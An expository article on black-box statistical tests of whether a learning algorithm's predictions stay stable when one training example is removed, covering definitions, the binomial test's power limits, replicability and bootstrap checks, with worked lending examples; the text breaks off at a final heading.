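# Testing whether a learning algorithm's predictions are stable under retraining, and the limits on such tests' power

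## Background: training runs, random seeds and hypothesis tests

A learning algorithm is stable if its predictions barely change when it is retrained on slightly different data. Statisticians have studied stability since the 1970s, mostly by proving that particular algorithms have it, but nobody knows how to write such a proof for much of the machine learning in use today. The alternative is to train the algorithm, change the data slightly, retrain it and compare the predictions. Judging how much this comparison can establish requires a few ideas about training and hypothesis tests.

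### Training runs and what can change between them

A learning algorithm A takes a training set and a random seed and returns a fitted model. The training set is a list of n examples, each pairing a description X with an answer Y. For a lender, X might be a borrower's income and debts, and Y whether the borrower repaid. The fitted model is a function that takes a new applicant's X and returns a prediction.

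The random seed is a number that fixes the random choices an algorithm makes during training. A neural network, for instance, usually starts from random weights and goes through its examples in random order. With the same data and seed, the algorithm in principle returns the same fitted model. Some algorithms make no random choices, so the seed has no effect on them. One example is ridge regression, which fits a linear formula while penalising large coefficients.

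People easily confuse an algorithm with a fitted model because most everyday evaluation concerns the fitted model. A team sets some data aside, trains a model on the rest and counts its errors on the held-out data. In the seminar talk *Evaluating a black-box algorithm*, Barber asks whether this teaches us anything about the algorithm itself or only about the model it produced from one data set. Stability is a property of the algorithm rather than of a single fitted model, because it describes how fitted models compare with each other.

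If the lender retrains, the smallest change in the data is to one record. A borrower might ask for a record to be deleted, or a clerk might swap one record for another. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) point out in *Stability and Generalization* that if removing any one example changes the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) by at most β, then replacing one changes it by at most 2β, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition.

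Drawing a new sample of n borrowers is a much larger change than replacing one. It amounts to n single replacements, so the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 2nβ on the total movement. Even if β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is the standard Bousquet and Elisseeff set for calling an algorithm stable, this bound does not shrink as n grows. An algorithm can therefore change little when any single record is removed and still return a rather different model on a new sample.

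The lender may also keep every record and change only the seed. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) compares a run on n examples with a run on n − 1 of them under the same seed, so it doesn't measure the effect of a new seed. An algorithm that ignores its data and predicts a number set by the seed is perfectly stable when a record is removed, but every new seed changes all its predictions. Researchers use the word "stability" for many such sensitivities, and *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber and Samworth, 2026) also applies it to corrupted data values. Work on testing has concentrated on the removal of one training example.

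### Samples, tests and a batch of bolts

The theory assumes that every example is an independent draw from one unknown probability distribution. "Independent" means that, if the distribution is known, one borrower's record gives no information about the next one's. "One distribution" means that the population does not change while the lender collects the data. Real lending data do not fully satisfy either assumption, most obviously when economic conditions change, and this weakens guarantees that depend on them.

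A labelled example has both X and Y, but some of the data may be unlabelled and have only X, like an applicant whose loan is still running. Unlabelled examples cannot serve as ordinary training data here, but they are useful for checking stability, because we can see whether two fitted models agree about an applicant without knowing whether the applicant will repay.

A hypothesis test is a rule for drawing a conclusion about a population from a sample, with a known limit on the probability of one kind of mistake. Suppose a factory receives a large batch of bolts and wants to accept it only if at most 10% are defective. Checking every bolt costs too much, so an inspector checks a random few. The inspector may accept a bad batch or reject a good one, and the test limits the probability of the first mistake. The inspector assumes that the batch is bad (the null hypothesis) and accepts it only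 on evidence that a bad batch would rarely produce. The false-positive rate is the highest probability of accepting a bad batch, and the inspector sets a ceiling for it in advance, say 5%. Power is the probability of accepting a good batch.

One workable rule is to check 29 bolts and accept the batch only if all of them are sound. If exactly 10% of the batch is defective, it passes with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, and worse batches pass less often. With 28 bolts the figure would be 5.2%, just over the 5% ceiling. The test's power depends on how good the batch is. A flawless batch always passes, a batch with 1% defective passes about 75% of the time, and one with 5% defective passes only about 23% of the time, although its defect rate is half the limit. Failing the test therefore means only that the inspector lacks the evidence to call the batch good, not that the batch is bad.

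If the inspector can test only five bolts, a batch at the 10% limit yields five sound ones 59% of the time, so accepting every such batch would far exceed the 5% ceiling on false positives. To stay within the ceiling, the inspector can accept only about one in twelve of the batches that yield five sound bolts, chosen at random. A flawless batch is then accepted with probability 8.5%, which is the test's power. An inspector who tests no bolts and accepts one batch in twenty at random has a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 5%. Power should therefore be judged by how far it exceeds 5%, and testing five bolts adds only 3.5 percentage points.

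Readers who know industrial inspection may be used to the opposite convention. In the engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, a "Type I error" is the rejection of a good lot, which is the producer's worry. Luo and Barber use the term for the user's worry, that a test certifies an algorithm as stable when it is not. In their setting, the learning algorithm corresponds to the lot, and a defect is a prediction that changes too much when one training example is removed. The analogy is imperfect because checking a bolt takes little effort, whereas a single independent check of an algorithm uses up an entire training set and requires two training runs.

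### Why stability is worth having

The best-developed reason is generalisation, meaning that a model does about as well on new cases as on the ones it trained on. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove a bound for algorithms with what they call uniform stability: whichever example one removes, from whichever training set, the loss at any point changes by at most β. If losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − η

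true error ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + M) · √(ln(1/η) / 2n).

The bound is useful only if β is small enough. With 10,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and η = 5%, a β of 1/n means the true error exceeds the training error by at most about 0.06. If β is 1/√n, which is still only 0.01, the bound allows a gap of nearly 5, which is uninformative because the true error cannot exceed 1.

Some methods for putting a margin of error around a prediction, such as the jackknife, also rely on stability. The jackknife refits the model with one example left out at a time.

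Stability also matters to the people a model makes predictions about. Suppose a lender's model approved an applicant last week but refuses them this week after a routine update. The applicant will want to know what changed, and one other customer's record in the training data would be a poor explanation. Barber and Samworth mention trustworthiness and interpretability among the aims that lead people to value stability in its own right. This argument is less formal than a theorem about error rates, but people outside statistics would probably find it the most natural.

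A stable algorithm can still predict poorly. For example, an algorithm that returns the same model whatever the data has β = 0. Its training error is an excellent estimate of its true error, but the true error may be very high.

### From proofs to tests

The early results concern nearest-neighbour rules, which classify a new point using the k closest training points, usually by majority vote. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied the leave-one-out estimate of such a rule's error, which is the fraction of training points the rule misclassifies when it classifies each one using only the others. They proved that the mean squared gap between this estimate and the true error rate is at most a constant divided by n, the number of training points. The constant depends only on k and the number of classes, so the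 bound holds for every distribution.

The role of stability is easier to see in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979). One of its lemmas bounds the mean squared gap by 1/n plus six times the probability that deleting one training point changes the decision at a new point. For nearest neighbours that probability is at most k/n, because the deleted point can matter only if it was among the k closest. Each point has a k-in-n chance of that, since all n are drawn from the same distribution. With k = 5 and n = 10,000, the probability of a changed decision is at most 1 in 2,000, and the typical gap (root mean square) is at most about 5.6 percentage points. Devroye and Wagner also showed that the probability of a large gap falls exponentially as n grows, and they studied another family of classifiers in *Distribution free performance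 bounds for potential function rules* (1979).

This approach was attractive because the main alternative, the theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, gives no useful bounds for nearest neighbours. That theory limits an algorithm's error by measuring how rich a set of functions the algorithm can choose from, and for nearest neighbours the set is infinitely rich in the relevant sense. Bousquet and Elisseeff describe stability as concerning how an algorithm searches and not only the size of the space it searches. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) dates the idea of stability to Rogers and Wagner, while *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) gives an earlier use, by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974.

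Bousquet and Elisseeff turned a collection of results about particular rules into a general method, which they applied to ridge regression. Suppose the answers lie between 0 and 1, the descriptions are vectors of length at most 1, and λ is the weight on the penalty for large coefficients. Then removing one of n examples changes the squared error at any point by at most 2/(λn), which is 0.002 when λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000. This bound holds for every data set and every new case, and calculating it requires no training.

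Nearest neighbours do less well by this strict standard. With some training sets the vote is nearly tied, and deleting one point can change the prediction substantially. Such deletions are rare, but they make the worst-case guarantee trivial. This is one reason to consider how often a prediction changes as well as how much it can change.

The proof for ridge regression depends on the convex loss and the penalty, which together limit how far any single example can move the solution. Many modern training procedures have neither safeguard in a usable form. Bousquet and Elisseeff also warned that their method could not be expected to give good bounds for algorithms that simply minimise training error. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the theory to algorithms that depend on a seed, and in 2016 Hardt, Recht and Singer proved stability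 results for stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train most neural networks. But a real pipeline may also include data filtering, automatic tuning and an automatic stopping rule, and a theorem about one component does not cover the whole pipeline. Luo and Barber judge that many complex algorithms are visibly unstable in practice, and that others may be too complicated for anyone to prove a guarantee.

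Byol Kim and Rina Foygel Barber framed stability as a question for statistical testing in work posted in 2021 and published in 2023. They treated the algorithm as a software function that an analyst can call but whose code the analyst cannot read. The analyst may run it on real, reshuffled or invented data, with any seeds, and study the output. The bound on the false-positive rate must hold for every algorithm and every distribution, since the analyst has no grounds for ruling any out. Kim and Barber put no finite limit on the number of training runs. Luo and Barber later added one and extended the analysis to data that can take only finitely many values, such as yes-or-no answers.

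## What it means for predictions to be stable

Testing a pipeline for stability requires a definition by which it is either stable or not. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) uses a definition that had already appeared in work on the jackknife under the name "out-of-sample stability". Luo and Barber kept the same definition.

### The definition and the instability rate

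Draw n labelled examples and one new description, Xₙ₊₁, independently from a distribution P, and draw a random seed. Train the algorithm on all n examples to get a fitted model fₙ. Then train it again with the same seed, leaving out the last example, to get fₙ₋₁. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable if

P( |fₙ(Xₙ₊₁) − fₙ₋₁(Xₙ₊₁)| > ε ) ≤ δ.

Here ε is the largest change in a prediction that we are willing to ignore, in the prediction's own units, and δ is how often we tolerate a larger one. If the lender's model outputs a probability of repayment, then ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 mean that removing one borrower moves a new applicant's score by more than two percentage points at most 5% of the time. The definition removes the last example, but removing any other would be equivalent, because the definition covers only algorithms for which the order of the examples makes no difference (apart from random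 shuffling).

The probability on the left is the instability rate, δ*. It is fixed but unknown, because P is unknown. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable exactly when δ* ≤ δ, so δ* is the smallest δ for which the algorithm is stable at a given ε. It depends on ε, since fewer predictions move by more than 0.05 than by more than 0.01. One could also fix δ and ask for the smallest ε at which the algorithm is stable. Kim and Barber show that the two questions are equivalent for testing, because a valid method for answering one can be converted into a valid method for the other.

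The instability rate is an average over training sets, new applicants and seeds, so it can be low even when some effects are very large. Suppose every training set of 10,000 borrowers contains one record whose removal changes every prediction by more than ε, while removing any other record changes nothing. A random removal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting that record, so δ* is only 0.01%. An instability rate of 1% could also mean either that every applicant has a 1% chance of a changed score, or that the score is almost certain to change for 1% of applicants, perhaps those from a region with few past borrowers.

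### Why the distribution and the sample size matter

Kim and Barber call the triple (A, P, n) stable, not the algorithm A alone. The one-nearest-neighbour rule (1-NN), which copies the label of the closest training point, shows why P belongs in the triple. Suppose n = 100 and each label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, whatever the description. The prediction changes if the removed point was the closest, which has probability 1/100, and the next-closest point has a different label, which has probability 2p(1 − p). For 1-NN, therefore, δ* = 2p(1 − p)/100, which depends on P through p.

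A second rule takes a majority vote among the five closest points. The removed point is one of the five with probability 5/100, and the sixth-closest point then replaces it. The vote flips only if the other four labels split two against two, which has probability 6p²(1 − p)², and the replacement's label differs from the removed one, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Multiplying the three probabilities gives δ* = 0.6p³(1 − p)³. A third rule returns the average of the five labels, so its prediction moves by 0.2 whenever the replacement's label differs.

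| Rule (n = 100) | ε | δ* if p = 0.5 | δ* if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | any below 1 | 0.50% | 0.18% |
| 5-NN, majority vote | any below 1 | 0.94% | 0.04% |
| 5-NN, average | 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 5-NN, average | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

When nine labels in ten are 1, voting among five neighbours is about four times as stable as copying one. When the labels are coin flips, voting is only about half as stable as copying, because close votes are common and five points can affect the result instead of one. Which rule is more stable therefore depends on the data. It also depends on ε. Averaging looks like the least stable of the three rules at ε = 0.1 but is perfectly stable at ε = 0.25, because its predictions change often but never by more than 0.2.

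For all these rules δ* shrinks as n grows, but some algorithms behave differently. Consider a pipeline that fits a ridge regression when it has fewer than 10,000 records and trains a large neural network when it has 10,000 or more. It may be very stable at n = 5,000 and unstable at n = 50,000. At n = 10,000, removing one record replaces the network with the regression, which might change almost any prediction. An analyst who tests this pipeline on small training sets, which takes less computation, would learn nothing about how it behaves at full size.

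Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, gives a simpler example. The algorithm returns the average of its data when n is even, and the average plus 1 when n is odd. If the data lie between 0 and 1, replacing one value moves the result by at most 1/n, but removing one moves it by about 1, however large n is. Stability under removal implies stability under replacement, but the reverse is false, because stability under removal also requires the algorithm to behave similarly at n and at n − 1. Lei considers the difference minor in practice. That seems right for most algorithms, though a pipeline whose settings depend on n is an exception.

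### Shared and independent seeds

The definition uses the same seed for both training runs. Elisseeff and colleagues explain that with a fresh seed, the predictions can change because of the seed as well as the data. Suppose a network gives an applicant a score of 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability, depending on the seed, and removing a borrower from the training data shifts either score by 0.001. With ε = 0.02, the instability rate is zero if the two runs share a seed and 50% if their seeds are independent.

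Both figures are correct. The shared seed isolates the effect of the missing borrower, so it suits the question of how much one person's record matters. Independent seeds show what the applicant would experience if the lender drew a new seed at every retraining. Kim and Barber also suggest using independent seeds when the analyst doesn't know how the algorithm generates its randomness or can't control it, as might happen with a commercial training service.

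Stability with independent seeds implies a weaker form of stability with a shared seed. Kim and Barber prove this by going from one model to the other in three steps:

- from the model trained on n examples with seed a to the model trained on n − 1 examples with seed b;
- from there to the model trained on n examples with seed c;
- from there to the model trained on n − 1 examples with seed a.

Each step compares runs with independent seeds, so each moves the prediction by more than ε with probability at most δ. The start and end points share seed a, and their predictions can differ by more than 3ε only if at least one step exceeds ε, which has probability at most 3δ. An algorithm that is (0.01, 0.02)-stable with independent seeds is therefore (0.03, 0.06)-stable with a shared seed. Stability with a shared seed gives no such guarantee for independent seeds. The algorithm that predicts a number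 set by the seed has an instability rate of zero with a shared seed, but its rate can be close to 1 with independent seeds.

Sharing a seed sometimes does little to make two runs similar. If the seed determines a random order for the training data, the same seed may put 10,000 records and 9,999 records in two unrelated orders, and the two runs will differ about as much as if their seeds were independent. For such cases, Kim and Barber define a third version, which allows any link between the random choices of the two runs as long as each run's choices, taken alone, follow their usual distribution. Elisseeff and colleagues used a link of this kind to study bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data. They used the same resamples for both runs, but deleted the missing record from each resample in the run on the smaller dataset.

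Stability under some such link is the easiest version to satisfy, because any algorithm that is stable with a shared seed or with independent seeds also meets it. It is harder to test, because the analyst would have to know which link makes the two runs agree best. The main results of Kim and Barber and of Luo and Barber concern the shared seed.

### Changes in loss and worst cases

The older definitions mostly concern the loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff's version of hypothesis stability limits the average change in loss at a new point when one training example is removed. If predictions and answers lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is the absolute error, the loss cannot change by more than the prediction does. An (ε, δ)-stable algorithm then has hypothesis stability of at most ε + δ, because the loss changes by at most ε except with probability δ, when it changes by at most 1.

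The converse fails because a prediction can change without changing the loss. If a borrower repays half of a loan and the predicted share moves from 40% to 60%, the absolute error is 10 percentage points both times. Bousquet and Elisseeff also define error stability, which compares only the models' overall error rates and so can miss even more changes in predictions. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each wrong about 10% of applicants can disagree about 20% of them if their mistakes fall on different people. The change in the prediction is the relevant quantity for an applicant who wants to know whether the next update will change a decision.

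Measured stability also depends on where we compare the predictions. Bousquet and Elisseeff's pointwise hypothesis stability measures the change in loss at the removed example itself. 1-NN always predicts a training point's label correctly, because the closest training point is the point itself, but once we remove that point, 1-NN predicts the label of the nearest remaining one. In the example with p = 0.9, its prediction there changes 18% of the time, against 0.18% at a new point. An analyst who measured stability on the training data would therefore overestimate how often predictions change for new applicants by a factor of 100.

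Uniform stability is the worst-case condition behind Bousquet and Elisseeff's generalisation bound. It is a powerful assumption in a theorem, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that many algorithms satisfy it, but Kim and Barber consider it unsuitable as a target for statistical inference. A sample from P shows how the algorithm behaves on data sets that P tends to produce. If the algorithm fails badly on a data set with a probability of one in a trillion, uniform stability fails too, but δ* barely changes and no realistic sample would reveal the problem. An analyst could refute uniform stability by finding a single bad pair of data sets, but confirming it by experiment would require trying every pair, and with real-valued data there are infinitely many.

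The worst-case standard is also too strict for many classifiers. Suppose the output is yes or no, and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Changing a decision then changes the loss by 1, so if the uniform bound is below 1, replacing a single example can never change a decision. We can turn any data set into any other of the same size by replacing one example at a time, so the algorithm must return the same classifier for all of them. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013) uses this result to motivate weaker definitions, and *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) describes a learning problem in which, for large enough samples, only a constant rule is uniformly stable under removal. (ε, δ)-stability permits large changes as long as they are rare, so an algorithm can satisfy it and still learn from its data.

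### Replicability: the same output from a fresh sample

Another line of work concerns repeating the whole study with new data. *Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Pitassi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea, now called replicability. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution, two runs on independent samples with the same random seed return exactly the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ.

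The 1-NN rule can be stable but far from replicable. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, removing one training example changes the prediction at a new point 0.18% of the time. Two 1-NN models trained on separate samples disagree at that point 18% of the time, and they will almost never agree at every point.

Replicability limits the effect of replacing one example. Suppose two data sets differ in one example, and a third is a fresh sample. With the same seed, the algorithm gives the same output on each of the first two as on the third, except with probability at most ρ. Its outputs on the first two therefore match except with probability at most 2ρ. This argument does not extend to removing an example. An algorithm that returns 0 when the number of examples n is even and 1 when n is odd is perfectly replicable at every n, yet removing one example always changes its output.

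The shared seed matters more here than in (ε, δ)-stability. Suppose two samples give estimates of 0.412 and 0.409 for a repayment rate. To make the outputs match, the algorithm can round its estimate to a grid with spacing 0.1. If the seed sets the grid's position at random, a boundary between grid cells falls in the 0.003 gap only 3% of the time, so the outputs agree 97% of the time. The rounding adds an error of up to 0.05. With a fixed grid, some population will have a true rate right on a boundary, and the estimates from two of its samples will fall on the same side only about half the time.

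This is an instance of a general limit. *The Role of Randomness in Stability* (Hopkins and Moran, 2025) reports that without shared randomness, no algorithm for a non-trivial task can guarantee identical outputs with probability above one half for all distributions. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) treats the shared random string as a model of the seed used in practice, which is easy to share. Sharing is easy within one team, but *Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) notes that it can be difficult, such as when the two runs happen in distant places or nobody recorded the randomness.

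Papers on replicability often discuss differential privacy as well. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) states a version in which replacing one record may raise the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. This ε is easy to misread because it limits a ratio of probabilities, not how far a prediction moves. Like uniform stability, the requirement applies to every pair of neighbouring data sets, but it compares the distributions of outputs across seeds. The algorithm that ignores its data and predicts a number set by the seed is therefore perfectly private.

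### Accuracy and flipped decisions

Stable algorithms can predict poorly. In the example where 90% of labels are 1, an algorithm that always predicts 0 has an instability rate of zero but is wrong 90% of the time. Always predicting 1 is just as stable and is wrong 10% of the time, the lowest possible error here. 1-NN is also very stable, but it is wrong 18% of the time because it copies a single label, which may be noisy. A vote among five neighbours reduces the error to about 10.7%.

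We can add any fixed function to an algorithm's predictions without affecting its stability. If a pipeline adds 0.3 to the score of every applicant from one town, the addition cancels when we subtract fₙ₋₁ from fₙ, so δ* stays the same. Similarly, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that uniform stability does not favour any particular kind of hypothesis. Even a perfect stability result is therefore no evidence that a model is accurate or fair, and a lender would need labelled data and a separate evaluation to find that out.

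Decisions can change even when ε is small. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score at least 0.5, and removing one borrower lowers an applicant's score from 0.501 to 0.499. The score changes by 0.002, well within ε = 0.01, but the lender now refuses the applicant. If the same happened to 40% of applicants, the lender would reverse 40% of its decisions while δ* remained zero.

How bad this gets depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. If a score moves by at most ε and the decision flips, the original score must have been within ε of the threshold. Therefore

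probability of a flipped decision ≤ δ* + probability that fₙ(Xₙ₊₁) is within ε of the threshold.

If ε = 0.01, δ* = 1% and 3% of applicants score between 0.49 and 0.51, at most 4% of decisions flip. The share of scores near the threshold is much easier to estimate than δ*, because the lender needs only unlabelled applications and one fitted model.

The lender can also apply the definition to its decisions by treating the threshold as part of the algorithm. The prediction is then 0 or 1, and for any ε below 1 the instability rate is the probability that a decision flips. A jump in the score from 0.6 to 0.9 no longer counts as instability, since the applicant is approved both times. A lender should therefore measure movement in the score if it uses the score to set interest rates, and flipped decisions if it only approves or refuses applicants.

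## How a stability test is built

The instability rate δ* is a probability, so the simplest way to estimate it is to repeat the experiment that defines it and count the outcomes. Each repetition takes substantial resources, so an analyst can rarely run many. A test therefore has to use a few repetitions to reach a decision with a known error rate.

### What a black-box test may do

Kim and Barber define a black-box test as a series of rounds. In each round the analyst:

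1. chooses a training set, a seed and some points at which to predict;
2. trains the algorithm on that set with that seed;
3. records the fitted model's predictions at the chosen points;
4. uses everything on record to choose the training set, seed and points for the next round.

After the last round, the analyst uses a rule chosen in advance to decide from the record whether to certify the algorithm.

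The analyst can use the results of earlier rounds to design later ones, and so follow up on surprises. For example, a lender that sees scores jump for applicants from one small town could build its next training sets with fewer and fewer borrowers from that town, to find out at what point the scores become unstable.

Kim and Barber even allow infinitely many rounds, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They exclude only reading the code and steps that no such list could cover, such as finding the largest difference between two fitted models over all possible applicants when incomes can take any real value. Luo and Barber require the test to stop after finitely many rounds, but they let the analyst inspect the formula of each fitted model, such as the coefficients of a linear one. Both definitions give the analyst more freedom than any real team has, so any limit proved for these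 tests also applies to the tests a team can run.

### Assumption-free validity

A rule that certifies everything is also a black-box test, so the definition needs a standard of reliability to go with it. Kim and Barber require that

P(the test certifies A) ≤ α for every A, P and n such that A is not (ε, δ)-stable.

The probability is over the draw of the data, the seeds and any random choices the test makes. The word "every" includes an algorithm that barely misses the standard, such as one with δ* = 10.01% when δ = 10%. The name "assumption-free" is slightly inaccurate, since the examples must still be independent draws from P and their order must not affect the algorithm.

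The test starts by assuming that the algorithm is unstable, just as the bolt test assumed a bad batch. This is the null hypothesis because a team that wants to rely on stability, for instance to justify a jackknife margin of error, is hurt more by wrongly certifying an unstable algorithm than by failing to certify a stable one.

If the test presumed stability instead, the ceiling would apply to false alarms, meaning stable algorithms that the test calls unstable. An analyst could then meet the ceiling without looking at any data, by calling every algorithm stable. Presuming instability prevents this, because an analyst with little data can then certify almost no algorithm as stable.

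### The binomial test

Kim and Barber's main example of a valid test uses hardly any of the freedom that their definition allows. It repeats the experiment in the definition of stability on separate pieces of the data:

1. Split the data into κ batches, each with n labelled examples and one extra point whose label is not needed.
2. In each batch, draw a seed and train the algorithm twice with it, once on all n examples and once without the last.
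3. Compare the two predictions at the batch's extra point.
4. Count the batches in which the prediction moved by more than ε, and call this number B.
5. Certify the algorithm if B is small enough.

With N_ℓ labelled and N_u unlabelled examples, the data ratio is κ = min{N_ℓ/n, (N_ℓ + N_u)/(n + 1)}, and the number of batches is κ rounded down. From here on, κ is a whole number. A lender with exactly 50,000 labelled records, no unlabelled ones and n = 10,000 gets only four batches, because five would use every record for training and leave none to test on. Adding five recent applications with unknown outcomes would allow a fifth batch, but labelled records are nearly always the scarcer kind.

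The batches share no records or seeds, and each one follows the definition of stability exactly. Each batch therefore shows a change with probability δ*, independently of the others, so B follows the Binomial(κ, δ*) distribution. The algorithm and the population affect B only through δ*, so the test is valid for any algorithm and any population. To test stability with independent seeds, the analyst draws two seeds per batch instead of one, and the same reasoning applies.

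The test uses one test point per batch, even though a fitted model can score thousands of applicants in a second. More test points would give a better estimate of how often predictions change for that batch's training set, but no information about other training sets, because all the scores come from the same two models. For example, if one training set in ten is fragile and its fragility affects every applicant, a thousand comparisons within one batch all have the same result.

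#### Where the line falls

The analyst sets the threshold for the hardest case, an algorithm right at the limit, for which B follows Binomial(κ, δ). It is the largest threshold that such an algorithm would pass with probability at most α.

With κ = 50, δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, an algorithm at the limit shows at most one change with probability 3.4%, and at most two with probability 11.2%. The test can therefore always certify when B, the number of changes, is 0 or 1, but not always when B is 2. When B = 2, it certifies at random with probability about 21%, which uses the remaining 1.6 percentage points and brings the false-certification rate to exactly 5%.

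With fewer batches, even a perfect record may not be enough. An algorithm at the limit gets through κ batches without a single change with probability (1 − δ)^κ. If this exceeds α, the test cannot certify every clean record, so it certifies a clean record with probability α/(1 − δ)^κ and never certifies otherwise. An algorithm whose true rate is δ* produces a clean record with probability (1 − δ*)^κ. Multiplying the two gives the power:

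power = α · ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^κ.

The formula holds when (1 − δ)^κ ≥ α, which Kim and Barber write as δ ≤ 1 − α^(1/κ). It also holds for any κ when δ* = 0, if values above 1 are read as 1. Outside these cases the test allows some changes, and one has to compute the power directly from the binomial distribution. The next table gives the power computed this way for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1.

| Batches (κ) | Labelled records if n = 10,000 | Power if δ* = 0 | Power if δ* = 1% | Power if δ* = 5% |
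|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 50,000 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 14% | 13% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 200,000 | 41% | 34% | 15% |
| 28 | 280,000 | 96% | 72% | 23% |
| 29 | 290,000 | 100% | 75% | 23% |
| 50 | 500,000 | 100% | 93% | 33% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 58% |

All the algorithms in the table are stable by the chosen standard, so an ideal test would certify every one. With ten batches, the binomial test fails to certify six out of seven perfectly stable algorithms. Kim and Barber proved that, for real-valued data, no black-box test with assumption-free validity can have more power than the formula gives.

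#### Certificates by lot

With fewer than 29 batches, as with the inspector's five bolts, the test can certify stability only by a random draw, even after a clean record. The draw is unrelated to the algorithm. It raises the test's error rate to the permitted level, which makes the comparison between tests exact.

Few teams would want to explain such a certificate to a regulator. They can instead drop the draw and certify only when the record alone justifies it. The test is then still valid, but it has no power with fewer than 29 batches. A team that keeps the draw must make it only once, because redrawing until the answer is yes would certify any algorithm with a clean record.

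When a correct test has low power, a large share of its certificates can be wrong. Suppose 100 pipelines, half of them perfectly stable and half just over the 10% limit, are each tested with five batches. On average the test certifies 4.2 of the stable pipelines and 2.5 of the unstable ones, so about 37% of the certificates are wrong. The ceiling α limits only how often an unstable algorithm passes. The share of passing algorithms that are unstable also depends on the test's power and on how common instability was to begin with.

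#### What a stricter standard costs

If every batch is clean, the test can certify stability without a random draw when (1 − δ)^κ ≤ α, so the number of batches κ must be at least ln α / ln(1 − δ). For α = 5%, this is close to 3/δ. Certifying δ = 0.1 takes 29 clean batches, δ = 0.05 takes 59, and δ = 0.01 takes 299. For the lender with n = 10,000, running 299 batches requires almost three million labelled records and 598 training runs.

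These numbers of batches are enough only if no batch shows a change. An algorithm whose true rate is half the limit gets through 29, 59 or 299 batches without a change only about 22% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, an algorithm must either be far more stable than the standard requires or be tested on many more batches, so that it can pass despite a few changes.

The arithmetic also applies outside retraining. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses the same threshold to certify explanations of individual predictions, which list the input features that mattered. Each trial changes which features are available to the model and checks whether its answer stays the same. A trial takes one evaluation of an existing model, so 299 of them take very little compute. The paper also gives a formula for estimating a rate to within a chosen margin in either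 direction. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the estimate takes 185 trials, while showing only that the rate is below 0.1 takes 29, all with no change in the answer.

A lender with 50,000 records could get its 29 batches by setting n = 1,700, but the certificate would then apply only to models trained on 1,700 records. If the lender wants to test the model it deploys, which is trained on all 50,000, κ is at most 1.

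### Reusing the data: the bootstrap version

An analyst can use the bootstrap to create any number of new training sets from the same records. Each set is made by drawing n records at random from the existing ones, putting each record back before the next draw. Kim and Barber describe a stability test that uses the bootstrap. It trains on each resampled set with and without its last record and counts the changes as before.

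Medical statisticians already use a similar method. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend at least 200 bootstrap samples for any new model that estimates patients' risks. The developers repeat the whole model-building procedure on each sample, including any tuning and variable selection, and compare each patient's new estimates with the original one. With 300 patients, for example, the refitted models gave estimates from 0.1 to 0.8 for a person whose original estimated risk was 0.5. That range is wide enough to show, without a hypothesis test, that the model is unreliable.

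A good result is harder to interpret. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* reports "good stability" from bootstrap refits. In 95% of the refits, a child with an estimated risk of 0.2 received a risk between 0.10 and 0.30, which is above the model's high-risk threshold of 0.08. The verdict seems reasonable for a decision at that threshold, but it is a judgement with no stated probability of being wrong, and more refits would not provide one.

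Bootstrap samples all come from one set of records, so they are not independent draws from the population, and anything missing from that set is missing from every sample. Suppose a pipeline is very stable except when the training data include a loan in a foreign currency. A faulty conversion step then adds 0.1 to every score if the number of records is even, and nothing if it is odd. If one loan in 50,000 is in a foreign currency, a training set of 10,000 has an 18% chance of containing at least one. When it does, removing a record changes every score by 0.1, so δ* is about 18%, well above a limit of 10%.

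Now suppose that the lender has 10,000 records. With probability 82% they include no foreign loan, in which case no bootstrap sample includes one either, and every round will be clean no matter how many the lender runs. A bootstrap test that certifies a pipeline when every round is clean would pass this unstable one about 82% of the time, when the ceiling was supposed to be 5%. The binomial test with 29 batches would pass it about 0.3% of the time, because it uses 290,000 separate borrowers. The example is contrived, but a test that is valid without assumptions must be valid for contrived algorithms too, and real pipelines have code that runs only on rare inputs.

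#### Repeated records

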